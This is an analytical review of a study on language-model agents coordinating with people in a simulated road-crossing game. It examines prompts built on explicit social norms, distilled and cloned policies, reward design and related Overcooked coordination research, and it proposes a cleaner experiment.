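However, the two studies used the strategy differently. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 make its prediction as a separate step. In the crossing study, every prompt required the model to answer with only a single number, its target speed, so it could not write down a prediction first unless it reasoned privately before answering. A fairer test would let the model state its prediction before choosing a speed. Prediction may also be harder at a crossing, since a person about to press a key is less regular than a program that always alternates.

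#### How much the open-loop results can show

Part of the baseline's difficulty may come from the prompts mistakenly overstating the vehicle's penalty for changing speed. A model that applied this penalty as written would rarely speed up or brake. With the baseline prompt, DeepSeek held its speed at two-thirds of the keyframes. The pedestrian's penalty is stated correctly, so Yang and colleagues could check this by comparing how often the models held their speed in each role. If they did so much more often as vehicles than as pedestrians, the wrong penalty would be a likely cause, and the norm-informed prompt might be helping partly by overriding it.

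The same network scores this test and produces the entropy values for the norm-informed prompt, and with 6,924 keyframes, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

Yang and colleagues chose small, fast models, partly to imitate how little time people have to think at a crossing. They didn't test any of the larger models available in 2026. A larger model might work out good behaviour from the baseline prompt alone, so that writing out the norms would add little, or it might follow the norms more skilfully. The results for five small models don't show which is more likely.

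### Scores in live games

In the live test, people played with four policies distilled from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one for each prompt. The average total score with the norm-informed agent was nearly four times that with the baseline agent. It was 12 per cent higher than with the risk-averse agent, 51 per cent higher than with the predict-first agent and 43 per cent higher than for human pairs.

The table converts these percentages into approximate points. Human pairs averaged about 83 points between them, and 43 per cent more is about 119. We calculated the agents' own scores from similar percentages, then subtracted them from the totals to get the people's scores. These are our calculations from rounded figures, not published scores, so the rows may not add up exactly.

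| The person's partner | Partner's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 21 | 10 | 30 |
| Predict-first agent | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Risk-averse agent | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Norm-informed agent | 51 | 67 | 119 |
| Another person | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The table seems about right because it closely matches two published numbers. Yang and colleagues give the person's average score with the norm-informed agent as 68, and the table gives 67. In the table, people's scores with the four agents average 42, which is also the published average for the 24 participants over all their games.

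#### Plain caution

The risk-averse agent, whose prompt differed from the baseline by one sentence about fearing a collision, beat human pairs by 23 points, or about 28 per cent. That is nearly two-thirds of the norm-informed agent's 36-point lead over human pairs. The three principles and their measurements added the other 13 points.

This is surprising given the open-loop test, where the risk-averse prompt looked too timid. The results probably differ because a live person can respond to an agent that slows down by going first and earning the bonus, which a recorded person can't do. Replay therefore seems to have understated the value of caution, and it could have overstated the norm-informed prompt's advantage over the risk-averse prompt in real encounters.

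#### Who gained

Compared with the average person in human pairs, the norm-informed agent earned about 10 points more per game, and the people playing with it earned about 26 points more. If both sides spent equally long changing speed, the gap between the agent and its partners would mean that the person went first in about two games out of three. The partners gained more than the agent even though the model behind it had instructions to maximise its own score.

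The separate scores are important because the predict-first agent would look like a good player if judged by its own score alone. It averaged 47, only 4 points below the norm-informed agent, but its partners earned less than half as much as the norm-informed agent's partners.

In the first experiment, participants averaged about 39 points per game against the rule-based program, slightly less than they earned against each other, so playing a machine doesn't by itself explain the gains.

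#### People who did better

The average human pair is also a weak baseline. The members of the best group of three averaged 64 points each in games with one another, for a total of 128. That group was the only one of the 32 to beat the norm-informed agent's total of 119, and three others beat the risk-averse agent's 106. The best group was probably lucky as well as skilled, since each group played only 108 games and a few crashes make a large difference. Still, Yang and colleagues' claim of "outperforming humans" means outperforming the average of people who had not encountered the game before that session.

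### How few collisions make the difference

A collision gives the pair −250 points. If a game that ends safely gives the pair 125 points on average, avoiding one collision is worth 375 points. To score 36 points more per game than human pairs, the norm-informed agent would then need to avoid only about 10 more collisions per 100 games. To score 13 points more per game than the risk-averse agent, it would need to avoid between 3 and 4 more per 100. That would be about 15 collisions over the 432 live games each agent played, or less than one per participant.

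The pair could also have saved the 13 points without any change in collisions, by spending about three-quarters of a second less per game changing speed. Yang and colleagues report only average scores for the live games, so we can't tell whether the norm-informed agent was safer than the risk-averse one or merely smoother. Counting the collisions would show which, and the difference matters on a real street.

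Rare, large penalties also make average scores unreliable. If about one game in 20 ended in a collision, the difference in average score between two equally good agents over 432 games each would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. A 13-point gap is a little over twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive, especially as games played by the same person aren't independent. The 36-point gap between the norm-informed agent and human pairs is too large for chance collisions to explain.

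The percentages also depend on the penalty. If safe games are again assumed to be worth 125 points, human pairs would collide in about 11 per cent of games, and people playing with the norm-informed agent in about 2 per cent. If the game had punished collisions half as severely and everybody had behaved the same way, the totals would be about 97 for human pairs and 121 for people playing with the agent, and the advantage would shrink from 43 per cent to 24. People would still score higher with the agent, but 43 per cent isn't a general measure of how much better it is.

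### Different people in different sessions

The human pairs and the people who played the agents both averaged 32 years old and included equal numbers of men and women, but their experiences during the sessions were less similar.

Each person in the live test played all four agents without knowing which was which. A quarter of the games were with the baseline agent, and people averaged only about 10 points in them. Somebody who keeps crashing is likely to become more careful with the next partner. That caution, rather than anything the agents did, could raise the person's total in games with the norm-informed and risk-averse agents. In the first experiment, only two of the 96 participants averaged less than 10 points against other people, so few had a comparable reason to become careful.

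The first experiment paid people by rank, so the agent's own score is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the norm-informed agent's advantage was 24 per cent rather than 43.

A better experiment would put human partners into the same sessions as the agents, so that each participant played both in random order, under the same payment rules and with the same recent experiences. If the norm-informed agent still did better than the human partners, neither the choice of participants nor the effect of meeting a bad partner could explain the result. Yang and colleagues already had the software for pairing people, so this would mostly have required more participants at a time.

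### What the live agents were

Each small network in the live test learned from the decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made in the open-loop test. The model made four decisions at each keyframe, or nearly 28,000 for each prompt if Yang and colleagues used them all. The networks therefore imitate a language model, and like models that imitate people, they may have to extrapolate to situations missing from the recordings. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the networks' decisions match the language model's.

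The scores of the baseline and predict-first agents raise some doubt about this step. In the open-loop test, DeepSeek behaved almost identically with the two prompts, and the forecast chance of a collision was not significantly different. But in the live test, the predict-first agent's total was about 2.6 times the baseline agent's. Either the two prompts differ in ways that don't show up in two seconds of replay, or training the networks exaggerated a small difference. The networks always take the most probable action, so a slight change in the model's preferences can completely change what they do.

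If training can turn nearly identical behaviour into a gap of almost 50 points, it could also have produced the 13-point gap between the norm-informed and risk-averse agents. Training several networks for each prompt, from different random starting points, would show how much the scores vary because of training. Yang and colleagues describe only one network per prompt, all for the same language model. It is unknown how the other four models, including the cautious GPT-5.4-Mini, would do with live people.

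#### Extra information

Besides the entropy values and the SVO angles, the norm-informed prompt appears to include a judgement about whether the model has an opening advantage, which the model has to work out for itself under the other prompts. The better open-loop results could come from this extra information rather than from the norms. For example, telling a model that the players' angles add up to nearly zero in effect tells it that both are going fast.

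The live test is more convincing on this point. All four networks received the same inputs, so the norm-informed network played without entropy values or angles. It had learned from decisions that the model made with their help, but it could apply anything it gained from them using only the shared inputs. The live scores also come directly from the game rather than from the outcome-prediction network.

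Yang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by giving a model the readings without the instructions, or the instructions without the readings. They could also test a prompt of similar length that gives sensible advice without mentioning norms, such as deciding early and not changing course without a reason. If that advice worked equally well, it would be hard to argue that the social content of the norms was responsible.

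### Removing one principle at a time

Yang and colleagues tested the three principles separately and in combination. With DeepSeek and recorded partners, adding any one of them to the baseline prompt significantly lowered the forecast chance of a collision, and adding all three lowered it the most. None of the combinations changed the chance of going first.

Advantage awareness needs only the starting conditions and the collision penalties, not entropy values or SVO angles. It helped on its own, which suggests that the benefits don't depend entirely on those measurements. But adding it to a prompt that already contained outcome predictability or value alignment did not further reduce the chance of a collision.

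Advantage awareness mattered most in self-play, where identical agents need a way to take different roles. Yang and colleagues conclude from the two tests together that all three principles are necessary.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Self-play shows that advantage awareness is important when two identical agents meet, and the test with recordings shows that the other two principles help an agent deal with somebody whose movements are already fixed. Neither test involved a live person, and the live test used only the full set of norms, so we don't know which principles helped the participants or whether one alone would have been enough.

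An agent with advantage awareness alone would be a particularly useful addition to the live test. It would need only a few sentences of instructions and no trained network to measure uncertainty. If it scored close to 119, engineers could leave out the two principles that are hardest to measure. A score closer to the risk-averse agent's 106 would be much better evidence for those principles than any test with recordings.

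### Norms of conversation

Evidence from a very different task also suggests that explicit norms can help a language model. In the 1970s, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to give enough information and to be truthful, relevant and clear. Listeners use these expectations to work out what somebody means when they can't tell from the words alone.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, built these norms into a GPT-4 agent that helps a person collect a gem in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. Before answering an instruction, the agent checks whether it breaks one of the norms. If the instruction leaves something out, the agent fills the gap by considering what the person is trying to do. If the instruction is impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous, the agent asks for clarification and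 offers options.

In one example, the instruction is to pass the red keys. The grid has three red keys, and two red doors stand between the person and a gem. The agent with norms treats the number of keys as missing information and fetches two. An otherwise similar agent without the norms fetches one, which isn't enough.

Over 55 instructions, the agent with norms took 95 per cent of the correct actions, compared with 75 per cent for the agent without them. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 228 characters rather than 401. It classified all the instructions correctly except three clear ones, which it treated as incomplete.

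However, Saad and colleagues report no human participants. The 55 instructions stood in for the person, and one of the researchers judged whether the answers were accurate, relevant and clear. The results show that the norms helped GPT-4 give answers this researcher considered right, but not that people would find the agent easier to work with. For example, somebody who asks for the red keys might want all three and be annoyed to get two.

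The agent with norms also had an advantage like the one in the crossing study. Both versions received 14 worked examples, but only the version with norms saw which norm each instruction broke and why, and it had to explain its own diagnosis before responding. This extra step may have helped regardless of whose norms it used, much as predicting first helped GPT-4 to take turns. Testing a third version that checks each instruction for problems, without any mention of Grice's norms, could separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the extra step.

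## Whether explicit norms beat imitation

All four agents in the live crossing test got their behaviour from a language model, so the test could not show whether imitating people would work just as well. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a tournament between eight small networks. Four were the distilled policies from the live test, one for each prompt, and the other four were trained to imitate people, using games of differing quality.

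| Clone | Human games it learned from |
|---|---|
| H1–2 | Safe games with total scores in the top third of the range |
| H1–4 | Safe games in the top two thirds |
| H1–6 | All safe games |
| Hum. | All games, including collisions |

A program picked the starting positions and speeds at random from ranges 50 per cent wider than those in the recordings. As a result, the position, the speed or both fell outside the recorded ranges in about 56 per cent of games.

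The norm-informed agent outscored the other three prompt-derived agents and all four clones. The clone trained on only the best games did worse than the other three clones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the logic of human coordination "cannot be recovered from trajectory imitation", and that engineers need to represent norms explicitly.

### Copying only the best games

Yang and colleagues think the H1–2 clone did badly because it had no examples of people recovering from a failure to coordinate. The scoring rule makes this plausible, because players in the top band spend a combined total of at most two seconds changing speed. Their games therefore contain very little braking, and when the clone and its partner speed up at the same time, the clone has few examples to draw on of anyone giving way.

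Choosing games by their score can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose 100 pedestrians are speeding up when they notice that the car is speeding up too. Eighty brake and lose enough points to put their games in the middle band. Of the 20 who keep going, ten get hit, and ten get across and lose few points because the driver happens to brake for a moment. Only those last ten games reach the top band, so a clone of the best games would always keep going and crash about half the time, while a clone of all 100 games would brake.

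The H1–2 clone also had fewer games to learn from, which might partly explain its low score. Yang and colleagues don't report how many games fell into each band. They could test whether the shortage matters by training another clone on a random sample of all the games, equal in size to the H1–2 set.

Under any of these explanations, the problem is the choice of recordings rather than copying itself. An engineer could instead choose the best players and keep all their games, including those that went badly. The best group of three had a higher average total than people and the norm-informed agent did in the live test. One group's games are very little training data, but a clone trained on the best five or six groups would be a much stronger competitor than H1–2.

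### The winning network was also an imitator

The norm-informed network learned by behaviour cloning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions and never received the norms itself. Its architecture, inputs, loss function and number of passes through the training data were the same as for the clones of people. The tournament therefore compared two teachers, a language model with written advice and a group of 96 people, rather than comparing imitation with another way of learning.

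This is a serious problem for the claim that examples can't teach the logic of coordination. A network trained only on examples of DeepSeek's decisions learned enough of what made them good to beat every clone of people. Yang and colleagues could reply that the examples were good only because the norms produced them. That may be right, and it would make explicit norms a useful way to create training data. But it would also mean that the clones of people lost because people are mediocre at this game, and even copying them perfectly would produce only mediocre play.

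A language model may also be easier to copy than a person. DeepSeek chose its speeds from a description of at most the last second of play, except for the running total of entropy in the norm-informed prompt, which goes back to the start of the game. The network gets nearly the same information. A participant could remember earlier games or still be nervous after a crash, and two participants could react differently to the same situation. These differences are noise to a network that only receives the last second.

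### Differences in the training data

The training sets probably differed in size as well, though the paper doesn't give their sizes. DeepSeek made four decisions at each keyframe, while Yang and colleagues trained the Hum. clone on people's keyframe decisions. If that means one decision per keyframe, the norm-informed network had about four times as many examples as the Hum. clone, and an even larger advantage over the other clones. Three of every four DeepSeek decisions also came after it had started to change the course of the game, so its network had examples of how to follow up an earlier choice. Retraining the norm-informed network on a quarter of its examples would show how much the extra examples matter.

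Splitting the keyframes evenly between accelerating, braking and holding speed may also have made the network brake in situations where most people held their speed. Suppose that in some situation people hold their speed 70 per cent of the time and brake 30 per cent of the time, and that holding is four times as common as braking across all games. To get equal numbers of each overall, the researchers have to keep four times as large a share of the braking moments. The balanced sample then has 120 examples of braking in this situation for every 70 of holding, so a network that always takes the most probable action will brake every time.

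The networks that copied DeepSeek avoid this distortion because the researchers chose the moments by what the person had done but recorded whatever the model decided. If the clones learned from the balanced keyframes, as the paper seems to imply, they are distorted copies of people, and some of their weakness may come from the sampling. Training the clones on a decision from every half second of every game would avoid the problem and provide many more examples.

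#### One network of each kind

Yang and colleagues trained every network with the same random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and the order of its training examples. With 1,000 games per pairing and role, luck within the games has little effect on the results. But all the games use the same eight networks, so they don't show whether a clone trained the same way with a different seed would have done better.

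A single reckless opponent can also shift an average over the whole tournament, and the baseline agent's low live scores suggest that it crashes often. Suppose the norm-informed agent avoids 20 more crashes per 100 games with the baseline agent than a clone does, and each avoided crash is worth 375 points. This raises its average total with that opponent by 75 points, and its average over eight opponents by about 9, even if the clone does equally well with the other seven. Avoiding a reckless network is useful, but the games with the Hum. clone as the partner would be more relevant to coordinating with people.

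The clones never played with live people, and their ranking could change if they did. The risk-averse agent did better with live people than expected from its test with recordings, probably because people could respond to its caution. People might also learn to compensate for a clone's habits, which another network with fixed weights can't do.

### Norms as rewards

In a second comparison, which didn't involve a language model's prompt, Yang and colleagues compared their two reinforcement-learning agents. RL-Base was rewarded only for the task, while RL-HSN's reward also included the norm terms. Both began as copies of the Hum. clone or a similar network trained on human games. In each practice game, the agent played an opponent picked at random from a pool of networks that copied people or language models. Each agent made 256,000 decisions in training.

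| At the end of training | RL-Base | RL-HSN |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of a collision | About 0.15 | About 0.05 |
| Sum of the two SVO angles | About 75° | About 90° |
| Cumulative entropy | Remained high | About 2.5 |

Both agents then joined the tournament, which now had ten entrants. RL-HSN came first on both self-score and total score. RL-Base also had a fairly high self-score, but its total was much lower, so it did well largely by leaving its opponents worse off. When RL-Base played the vehicle against the baseline agent, both scored close to zero.

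RL-HSN started as an imitator, so its success can't show that norms work better than imitation. It could still show that norms improve an imitator more than the task's own rewards do, but the two reward formulas also differ in ways that have little to do with norms.

The formula for RL-HSN includes a reward for raising the two players' joint welfare, *W*, which is the sum of their expected scores. Let *p*ₚ, *p*ᵥ and *p*꜀ be the forecast probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the vehicle goes first and that they collide. The expected scores are

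pedestrian: 100*p*ₚ + 50*p*ᵥ − 150*p*꜀

vehicle: 50*p*ₚ + 100*p*ᵥ − 100*p*꜀

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the sum is

*W* = 150(*p*ₚ + *p*ᵥ) − 250*p*꜀ = 150 − 400*p*꜀

Welfare in this sense depends only on the chance of a collision, not on who goes first or how long each player spends changing speed. The welfare term is therefore a second collision penalty, and its weight is twice as large for RL-HSN as for RL-Base.

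The entropy term penalizes the agent only when cumulative entropy exceeds 5.27, and RL-HSN ended training with an average of about 2.5. The term could have helped early in training or in unusually uncertain games, but it gave the agent no incentive to reduce entropy below the threshold. Something else must have caused the further drop, perhaps a lower risk of collision, since games that are clearly heading for a safe outcome also tend to be easier to forecast. Advantage awareness has no term of its own. This leaves the term for the SVO angles as the only one that clearly rewarded a norm throughout training, so it is unsurprising that the angles ended up close to the rewarded value.

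Yang and colleagues partly answer the complaint about collision weights. They chose both agents' weights by trying many combinations and testing them on 5 per cent of the human data, so the search could presumably have given RL-Base a heavier penalty too. But they don't explain what the search was meant to maximise. These terms are all small compared with the reward for the final score, which both agents received at 0.02 per point. For a pedestrian who goes first without changing speed, avoiding a crash is worth 250 points, or 5 units of reward. It is hard to tell from the formula which of the smaller terms made the difference, but removing them one at a time would settle this.

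RL-Base's final reward was also its own score, so we should expect it to push ahead when its opponents tend to give way. A better comparison would be an agent rewarded for the total score, with no entropy or SVO terms. If this agent matched RL-HSN, the benefit would come from rewarding both players' points rather than from the three principles.

Finally, RL-HSN's first place in the tournament is weak evidence of how it would do with strangers. Its practice opponents came from the same two families of networks as its tournament opponents, and may have included the same networks. RL-Base had this advantage too, so comparing the two is fair, but the other eight entrants lacked it.

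### Agents that coordinate without stated norms

If agents need explicit norms to coordinate well with people, agents without them should do badly. Researchers have tested such agents in Overcooked for years, so the game provides a good deal of evidence on this question.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used human data in two ways. They had a clone of people play the game directly, and they used a clone as a practice partner for another agent, which learned by reinforcement learning. In tests with a human proxy, the clone usually did better than agents trained only with other AI agents, and the agent that had practised with a clone did better still. A more sophisticated imitation method would not necessarily have helped the clone. In preliminary experiments, generative adversarial imitation learning produced worse models of people than behaviour cloning did.

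They then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one of three agents. People scored significantly higher with the agent that had practised with a clone than with the two agents trained without human data. In some kitchens they scored higher than pairs of people. The clone did not take part, but Carroll and colleagues infer that it would have done worse in those kitchens, because a copy usually can't outperform the people it copies.

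The agents behaved differently when somebody was in their way. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction and bumped into people repeatedly until the people gave way. The agent that had trained with a clone learned, without being instructed to, to keep to the shorter route when it was fetching soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's choice of direction when it was carrying onions.

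Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for its success. Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so practising with one exposes an agent to a wider range of situations. This variety might be what helps, rather than the partner's resemblance to a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens.

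#### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Later researchers tried to add variety to training without using human data. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves a copy of each at an early, middle and late stage of training. A new agent then trains with all the copies, so its partners range from beginner to expert. More recently, other researchers trained self-play agents in many different kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested, and found that this also made the agents better partners for people.

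*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called cross-environment co-play. The researchers first trained a group of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. The partners developed different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers then trained a new agent with these partners, again in varied kitchens. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which it can only do well by anticipating what its partner will do.

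The researchers recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 and assigned each to one of two kitchens. Each person played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. One agent was trained with cross-environment co-play, one with fictitious co-play, and the other four with more recent methods, one each. The researchers had trained eight agents per method from different random starting points and picked one at random for each participant, so that the results would not depend on a single unusually good agent.

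People scored significantly higher with the co-play agent than with any of the others. They also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating, and less likely to get in their way. Four of the five competing methods had trained in the test kitchen, which the co-play agent had never encountered.

The agent also seems to adjust to its partner's skill. A soup needs three onions, and in one situation the pot at the top of the kitchen has two while the nearer pot, on the right, has one. With a partner from a late stage of training, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner is likely to add the last onion. With a partner from an early stage, it is more likely to fill the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task from training, agents coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners. At the crossing, telling a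 language model to predict first did not significantly lower the forecast chance of a collision with recorded partners, but the agent distilled from that prompt scored far higher than the baseline agent in live games.

#### Learning when to wait and when to lead

The kitchen in *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the narrow path. Two cooks who can't talk to each other can make any of three salads, as long as both choose the same one and each adds an ingredient.

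The researchers first trained agents with simple partners that each always made the same salad. These agents learned to wait, see which salad the partner had begun, and then join in. The researchers then froze them and trained a new agent with them. Because its partners tended to wait, the new agent learned to start first, which it did in about 80 per cent of games. The agents learned these roles without a written rule that one cook should lead and the other follow.

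Twenty-five people each played ten games with this agent and ten with an agent trained by PACE, which rewards an agent for working out what kind of partner it has. People and the new agent delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent for people and the PACE agent (*p* = 0.024). Success with the new agent tended to rise over the five games of a round, but stayed flat with the PACE agent. People also felt less rushed with the new agent and found it more adaptive.

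Training in stages seems to matter more than the choice of network. Biswas and colleagues trained five other kinds of agent this way, including PACE, and all five did better with unfamiliar adaptive partners. One agent's success rate rose from 35 per cent of games to 92 per cent. But the agents' roles still come from the order of training, so two copies of the final agent could both start first and choose different salads. Advantage awareness addresses this same difficulty at the crossing.

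In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create variety among practice partners by penalising them for getting close to certain situations, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. In one test, four agents must each reach a different destination on a small grid. The destinations can be assigned in 24 ways, and separately trained agents often settle on different assignments. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with separately trained agents. With the new method, the scores were 982 and 957. Kang and colleagues report that their agents also coordinate well with people in Overcooked.

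#### What this means for explicit norms

None of these agents received a stated norm, and the three from 2026 trained without human recordings. Their success counts against Yang and colleagues' general claim that coordination with people depends on "explicitly representing the normative structure". Reinforcement learning can evidently produce a good partner if the training is varied enough.

But these studies don't show that norms are useless at a crossing. Cooks in Overcooked share a score, so an agent has no reason to push ahead at somebody else's expense. A cook who picks the wrong direction loses only a few seconds before trying the other. At a crossing, there may not be time to find out which convention the other side follows, so it helps to know the local one in advance. An agent that has practiced with every possible convention still has to guess at first which one it is facing, unless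 it knows which is common among people.

The tests with people also did not compare the three 2026 methods with a clone or a norm-informed agent. We therefore can't rank norms, imitation and varied practice by comparing scores from different studies, even when they use the same game.

### Staying close to people while pursuing a reward

Human recordings can tell an agent which convention is common, and a reward can tell it which human actions are mistakes. *Human-regularised reinforcement learning* uses both. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

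average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − λ × KL(π, τ)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and τ is a clone of people. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from the clone. It is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets how costly it is to depart from what people do. The best policy in each situation is

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ τ(*a* | *s*) × exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ)

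The agent starts from the probability that a person would take each action and adjusts it according to how well that action is likely to turn out (*Q*). It can estimate *Q* from experience or by planning, in which it simulates the next few seconds with a clone playing the other side.

Suppose 70 per cent of drivers in some situation accelerate and 30 per cent brake, but braking is worth 2 units more because it avoids crashes. With λ = 1, the agent brakes with probability

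0.3*e*² / (0.3*e*² + 0.7) = 0.76

With λ = 4, it brakes 41 per cent of the time, so it still mostly follows the drivers. With λ = 0.5, it brakes 96 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the agent can't tell which of two actions is better, because each works if the other side expects it. The values of *Q* are equal, so the agent does what people do. If 90 per cent of drivers in a town go first in this situation, the agent goes first 90 per cent of the time. It follows the local convention without anyone having identified it, and still corrects actions that reliably turn out badly. At a crossing, it would be much harder for explicit norms to beat this agent than to beat a plain clone.

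The method also has weaknesses. If people took an action only once in 1,000 times, then with λ = 1 that action needs an advantage of 6.9 units before the agent will take it even half the time. This usefully discourages strange behaviour, but it is a problem if the agent has to do something people rarely had to do, such as respond to a pedestrian who steps out late. Planning with a poor model of the partner can also fail badly. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it planned with one clone and then played with another.

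Earlier work also combined imitation with reinforcement learning for this kind of problem. Carroll and colleagues discuss observational self-play, which mixes self-play with imitation so that an agent settles on the same convention as the people in its data. They didn't adopt it because it assumes those people have already reached an equilibrium, whereas real people make mistakes. RL-HSN in the crossing study is related because it starts as a clone and then learns from rewards. But its reward formula has no penalty for departing from the clone's behavior, so it could lose human habits that the rewards don't reinforce.

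### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether explicit norms add anything to imitation, researchers would need to change only the norms. They could use the existing crossing game and have each participant play with the following partners in random order, without knowing which is which.

| Partner | Learns from human games | Final reward | Explicit norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | Yes | None | None |
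| Quality-aware clone | Yes, with each game's score band as an input | None | None |
| Regularised learner | Yes | Total score | None |
| Regularised learner with norms | Yes | Total score | All three, as reward terms |
| Norm-prompt network | No | None | In its teacher's prompt |
| Plain-advice network | No | None | None, but general advice of the same length |
| Another person | – | – | – |

The most informative comparison would be between the two regularised learners, which would have the same starting network, practice partners and collision penalties. If the one with norms did better, only the norms could explain the difference. A tie would mean that human data and a reward for the total score already provide what the norms were supposed to add.

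The quality-aware clone would test whether the clones in the tournament lacked norms or only information about which games had gone well. It would learn from every game, including failures, and engineers would then ask it to play as people did in the top band. It could still mistake a lucky risk for good play, so it might also need the player's average over many games. The two networks that copy a language model would show whether the social content of the norms matters or whether any sensible advice would be enough.

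Each type of agent should have several networks with different random seeds and equally large training sets. The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If about one game in 20 ends in a crash, they would need about 700 games with each partner to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point difference in total score, like the one between the norm-informed and risk-averse agents in the live test. About 40 participants could play that many games if each played 18 with each partner. Games with the same person or the same network aren't independent, so a realistic number would be higher.

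The researchers should report collisions, self-scores and who went first, as well as total scores. They should also ask participants whether each partner behaved considerately, since a norm might improve how people feel about an encounter without changing the scores.

They could then repeat the experiment with a gap in the recordings, for example by leaving out every game in which the pedestrian started closer. They would have to infer the norms from the remaining games too, or the norms would include information that the clones didn't have. They could still learn a rule such as "whoever starts closer goes first" from games in which the vehicle started closer, and then apply it to the missing cases. A clone would have to extrapolate to those cases from positions and speeds. If explicit norms have an advantage over imitation anywhere, it should be in the omitted games.
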